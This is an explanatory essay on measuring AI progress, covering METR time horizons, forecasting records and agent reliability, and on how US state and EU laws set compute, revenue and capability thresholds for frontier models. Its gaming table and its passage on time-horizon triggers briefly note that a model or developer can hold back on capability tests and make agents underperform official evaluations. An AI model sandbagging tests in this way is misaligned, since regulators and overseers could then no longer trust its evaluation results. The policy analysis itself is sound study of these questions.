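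Time horizons also rose faster from 2024, which seems to confirm the index. But Lewis thinks METR's suite has the same flaw. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while longer ones require many steps in a row. If one model gets 90% of steps right and another 95%, they differ by five percentage points on a single step and by 25 points on a chain of ten. A model that improves steadily will seem to improve faster when it moves from the short tasks to the long ones.

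He also finds that a model's total score on METR's suite closely predicts its horizon, which doubles with about every six extra percentage points. The same results would therefore form a fairly straight line if plotted as scores and a steep curve if plotted as hours.

How large an advance appears depends heavily on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but in doublings it was about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2. Lewis finds the first conclusion absurd and suggests that measuring in minutes exaggerates differences in ability, because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty.

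His explanation of the 2024 acceleration is plausible but unproven. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may separate models better and the index may correct for this properly. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, as his explanation predicts. A better test would be to recalculate the index with a fixed set of benchmarks that covers models from before and after 2024, but few old benchmarks can still separate new models.

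The objection weakens some forecasts more than others. A claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled depends on the intervals of an index, so all the problems Lewis describes apply to it. A forecast that models will complete month-long tasks by a certain date needs no scale of ability, because a month of human work means the same thing on any chart. The forecast still needs a separate argument that completing month-long tasks is enough to automate research.

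Lewis concludes that economic measures, such as what customers pay, are the least bad summary. They don't measure ability either, but people already know why it would matter if unemployment doubled.

### One set of data, several futures

Even if everyone accepted hours as the unit, the existing measurements would not determine the shape of the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the TH1.1 results with a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. One shape is a steady exponential, two allow growth to speed up, and the last levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts at 50% success differ:

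| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, speeding up | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
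| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon less than a year apart, but they reach the distant threshold more than two years apart. Forecasts of full automation often rely on similarly distant thresholds.

In a reply to the post, someone familiar with METR's data said that measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves, leaving the steady exponential and a slightly faster power law. The post's author then added the older models and found that the curves still fit about equally well. The older models also add a bend to the data that none of the smooth curves matches well.

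Newer results favour the faster curves. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026 and horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach a horizon of one working month around April 2027, almost a year before the earliest date in the steady curve's interval. But Astra's figure comes from METR's new suite, and a different mix of tasks could have raised every model's horizon without any change in the trend.

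The post also argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. An AI model that solves a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time may do much worse on a random task of that length, since some are far harder than average. On the steady curve, this correction moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the principle, but his own statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the post counted errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

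Naam points out that several well-known forecasts use METR's data or, like METR, measure progress by task duration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If easily graded tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research, all these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, whichever curve they use.

### How forecasters have fared

Panels of forecasters can combine many kinds of evidence instead of extrapolating a single trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, what they would expect after various hypothetical test results. For example, they asked how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers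 on a range of AI research tasks by 2027.

Questions of this kind distinguish forecasters who disagree about when models will pass a test from those who agree on the timing but disagree about what passing would change. A chart of time horizons can help only with disagreements about timing. The pilot had 18 participants, too few to represent expert opinion in general.

Panels have forecast specific AI measures poorly, usually by underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The 73 forecasters who predicted MMLU scores before Chinchilla had also underestimated progress.

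People who follow AI closely have also been surprised. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates are among the earliest, had given benchmark trends only about a 4% chance of speeding up as they did.

These errors don't prove that today's early dates are right. Forecasters who underestimated test scores may still overestimate how quickly high scores lead to automated research. The *AI 2027* group postponed its dates in December 2025 and then moved them earlier three times in 2026, so it may also have given too much weight to the most recent evidence in its latest forecast.

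### Forecasting from reliability or learning

The best-known forecasts rarely start from reliability, although the milestones they predict depend on it. A company won't replace its engineers with an agent that fails unpredictably, even if the agent can complete very long tasks.

Reliability is hard to forecast partly because the record is short. Princeton's measurements cover two years of models on two benchmarks, while METR's time horizons go back to 2019. Success rates also can't be extrapolated far in a straight line, because the line soon passes 100%. A forecaster would do better to track how long the failure rate takes to halve. If an agent fails 20% of tasks and its failure rate halves every year, the rate would fall to 1% in a little over four years and to 0.1% in seven to eight.

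Testing such a forecast would be expensive, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 10,000 runs to observe ten failures. Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable for an automated coder. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether another agent can catch it, so there may be no single threshold.

There is even less data for forecasts based on learning from experience. ARC-AGI-3 scores go back only to March 2026, which is too recent to show a trend. Tests of lasting improvement are slow, and a forecaster would need results from successive generations of models.

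A forecaster would also need to know how much learning a milestone requires. Some people think automated research depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. An agent might learn this by seeing the results of thousands of its own experiments, but no established test measures how quickly it would learn.

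## Which measures laws and safety policies use

Forecasters now rely heavily on task duration, but the main laws on advanced AI still use training compute to define which models they cover. Three US states also consider the developer's revenue, and they require large developers to set their own capability thresholds.

### The legal tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government if they planned or carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

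The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than this amount in total. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider also has to notify the authorities within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Recital 112 in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act.

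A smaller model can also fall under these rules if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California returned to a threshold of 10^26 training operations in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

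New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois adopted the same two tests in July. It was also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

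| Law | Compute test | Company test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
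| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

### The case for compute as a first filter

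Training compute is available early and easy to check, and Heim and Koessler point out that it also tracks cost. They estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. If a compute threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has to file some reports and run some tests. If the same threshold required the developer to withhold the model, the mistake would be far more serious. European law already uses rough filters like this. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess their systemic risks, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

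Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, and that these have consistently been the models trained with the most compute. The second claim is weaker now, because GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 although it was probably trained with less compute. But a compute threshold still works as a filter if it includes all the leading models, even if compute doesn't rank them correctly.

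### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) disputes the assumption that a certain amount of compute marks a change in risk. When she wrote, no model in use met the executive order's criteria. The threshold therefore reflected a belief that future models would bring new dangers, and it did not address harm from existing ones. She argues that people are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale, and that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

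Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only loosely related to risk, because the links from compute to a model's loss, from loss to capabilities and from capabilities to risk are all inexact. But they think Hooker's essay neglects what thresholds are for and misdescribes the rules that already use them. Both the executive order and the EU AI Act used a compute threshold mainly to require information and testing, and the results could then help decide which safeguards a model needed.

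This reply answers the objection that thresholds burden harmless models. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter that misses them never triggers the tests that would reveal the danger. Better training methods make such misses more likely, since they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Even at a threefold fall per year, it would have taken about 4 × 10^24, which is still below both the EU and American thresholds.

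That seems to call for a lower threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it. Regulators could soon have too many models to examine, including some that are years behind the best. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2026, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 will exceed it by the end of 2028, and that about 165 will exceed 10^25.

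Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what lawmakers want to regulate. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow. If lawmakers are concerned about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to acquire that ability.

California's law leans towards the first aim. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they cover models "at the frontier". It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations are close to Heim and Koessler's criteria. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold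 itself.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, also suggests thresholds that change over time, other measures of risk, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in which ones the law covers. Clearer counting rules matter most when it is uncertain which operations to include.

### Inference compute

None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after release to answer questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it.

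Ord has used an estimate that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in pre-training is worth about 32 times as much inference. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, might then match one trained with 10^26 if it used 32 times as much compute per answer. An answer that normally costs 10 cents would cost $3.20, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users but not for someone who needs help with one cyberattack.

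*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that performance levels off unless researchers find ways to use the extra inference compute, so a model like GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. Even so, adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't solve the problem, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know during training.

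### Distillation

Distillation can keep a capable model below the threshold, though the EU's rules count part of the compute involved. Recital 111, again in Mishcon de Reya's edition, includes synthetic data generation in the total, so the compute a large model uses to produce training examples counts towards the small model's total.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data usually adds little to the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 5 × 10^24, the total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU's threshold. This total excludes the compute used to train the large model.

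In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Fenwick doubts that a company could escape the EU rules this way, since the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. The American state laws have no such fallback. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause. The old clause might have missed the small model in this example anyway, because the model would have cost about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

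### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws described pre-training, that later training usually added only about 1% to the total, and that counting it would require companies to measure their models again after every small change.

The second reason has become weaker. If a company's reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of its pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, the two are equal after eight months. The state laws count both kinds of compute. For example, a developer that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds California's threshold, but would be well below it if only pre-training counted.

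Heim and Koessler's third reason still holds, especially when one company modifies another's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If every such change counted as creating a new frontier model, California's law might cover thousands of small firms. The law avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. A firm that adds 10^24 FLOP of training to a freely available model would probably not qualify, even if the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This definition keeps the law manageable, but it also excludes a firm that uses that small amount of training to remove the original model's safeguards.

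### Testing the company's revenue

A revenue test is easy to apply because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and auditors can check the figure. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The states therefore use it together with the compute test, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under these laws.

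The test can also miss well-funded newcomers. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion within months, and a company like that could train a very large model before it sold anything. In California it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but wouldn't need a safety framework. New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have been more likely to cover it.

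Another approach is to regulate the company instead of individual models. Its supporters can argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, such as how well it guards its model weights and what it lets unreleased models do. Duties placed on the company also apply however it improves its models, whether by distillation, inference or a larger training run.

California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. In Illinois, auditors will also examine internal controls. The bill version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. But the auditors will mainly check whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework, so a company could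 pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully.

Regulating only large companies also leaves out small ones that build on other people's models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Under all three state laws, a large developer must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, explain how it tests for them and apply safeguards based on the results. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

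The developer chooses the thresholds but then has to keep to them. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the developer's own framework. The original limit was $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses such thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is at the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It is at the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires strong safeguards before the release of a High model, and also during the development of a Critical model, because someone could steal it or it could do harm inside the company.

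OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began releasing Astra two days later and planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

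The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls and restrict access. But a company can't test a model until it has trained at least an early version. By the time OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical rating, people inside the company were already working with Astra. A compute threshold would have applied from the start of training, because under California's law a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

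Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished models and adding safeguards when they can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in August. They also need to review their tests often, because only seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one. The state laws require developers to review their frameworks only once a year.

### Where reliability already appears in law

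EU law already sets reliability requirements, but they depend on what a system is used for. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

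Article 15 sets no minimum score. That makes sense for a law covering many uses, because an acceptable error rate for sorting job applications might be far too high for a medical device. But the article leaves much of the detail of its requirements to technical standards. Article 15's duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments have moved high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

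In the United States, the Princeton group behind the agent reliability metrics has asked officials to adopt similar ideas. In March, it submitted *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. The group argues that an unreliable agent is a security risk even if nobody attacks it. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases isn't enforcing the company's policy. In a 2024 case involving Air Canada's chatbot, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told a customer.

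The researchers recommend that companies set minimum reliability scores that an agent must meet before it can take consequential actions, and retest the agent regularly because updates can change its behaviour. The minimum should be higher if no person reviews the agent's work. They want NIST to standardise the tests and help set different requirements for fields such as health care and finance. They also propose a system for reporting failures, modelled on the one US aviation uses.

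These proposals address a gap in the compute-based laws, under which a company has the same duties whether its agent fails once in ten tasks or once in 10,000. But the metrics may be too new to write into a statute. The submission used results from February, before the researchers corrected their consistency formula, so a legal minimum based on the old scores would have changed meaning within months. A standards agency can revise a formula much more easily than a legislature.

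### How each measure fares

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure on the four features that a regulator needs.

| Measure | When known | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Related to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Before training | With access to the model | No, a smaller model can be better | Weakly |
| Training compute | Before training | Yes, through the chip supplier | Mostly, apart from distillation and inference | Weakly |
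| Company revenue | Before training | Yes, from accounts | Mostly | Very weakly |
| Dangerous capabilities | After some training | With access to the model | No, a model or developer can hold back | Closely |
| Factual reliability | After training | Yes, with private questions | Partly | Depends on the use |
| Agent reliability | After training, with a harness | Yes, with many repeated runs | Partly | Closely, for a known use |
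| Time horizon | After training, with a harness | Yes, but at high cost | Partly | Indirectly |
| Speed of learning | After training, with a harness | Yes, with private games | Partly | Unclear |
| Incident records | After release or internal use | Only if companies report fully | No, companies can fail to report | Directly |

Measures available before training are only weakly related to harm, and the closely related ones come later, so lawmakers use several in turn. California law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies have the most duties. Capability tests then guide the safeguards, and incident reports show what went wrong. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's law.

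### Could task duration trigger legal duties?

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that if a busy policymaker can follow only one indicator of AI progress, it should arguably be METR's time horizon. The post advises policymakers to watch how fast horizons grow and not to take any single model's figure too literally.

That advice is also a reason not to base a company's duties on the figure. If a law had covered every model with a horizon above 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it applied to Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Companies would also argue about the harness, the human completion times and how to score cheating. They would also have a reason to make their agents do badly in the official test.

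Lawmakers could allow for the uncertainty by choosing a lower limit. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a limit of 10 hours would take effect about seven months before the best models reached 40 hours. The lower limit would cover some models unnecessarily, which is acceptable if the only duty is to run further tests. A long horizon on software tasks suggests that a model can act for a long time without help, which matters for cyberattacks and for keeping the model under human control, but it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

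The growth rate could be more useful as a trigger for governments than for companies. For instance, a law could require officials to review the law's compute threshold whenever the longest measured time horizon had doubled three times. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular model had exceeded a limit, and holding the review a few months early or late would do little harm.

The EU could already take autonomy into account without a new trigger. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists a model's parameters, data and training compute among the criteria for designation, and also mentions its level of autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. The Commission could therefore treat a model's time horizon as one piece of evidence when it decides whether to designate it.

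### Could experience trigger them?

California's training compute threshold already counts the practice a model gets through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns from that practice. The best available test of that learning is ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored above 80% on it with one harness and below 80% with another, so a legal limit set at 80% would have applied to one setup and not the other.

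An agent that keeps learning after release would cause a more serious problem, since every duty based on testing depends on the tested system being the one people use. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts only compute used to improve a model before deployment. California's total includes compute the developer later uses to change the model's parameters, but an agent can also learn by saving notes, which requires no further training.

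Existing laws partly address AI systems that change over time. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operations. In California, a company must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has been substantially modified. Lawmakers could extend these rules to agents that change through use by requiring a new test after a fixed period of learning or whenever an agent gains access to new tools. This wouldn't require measuring how fast the agent learns.
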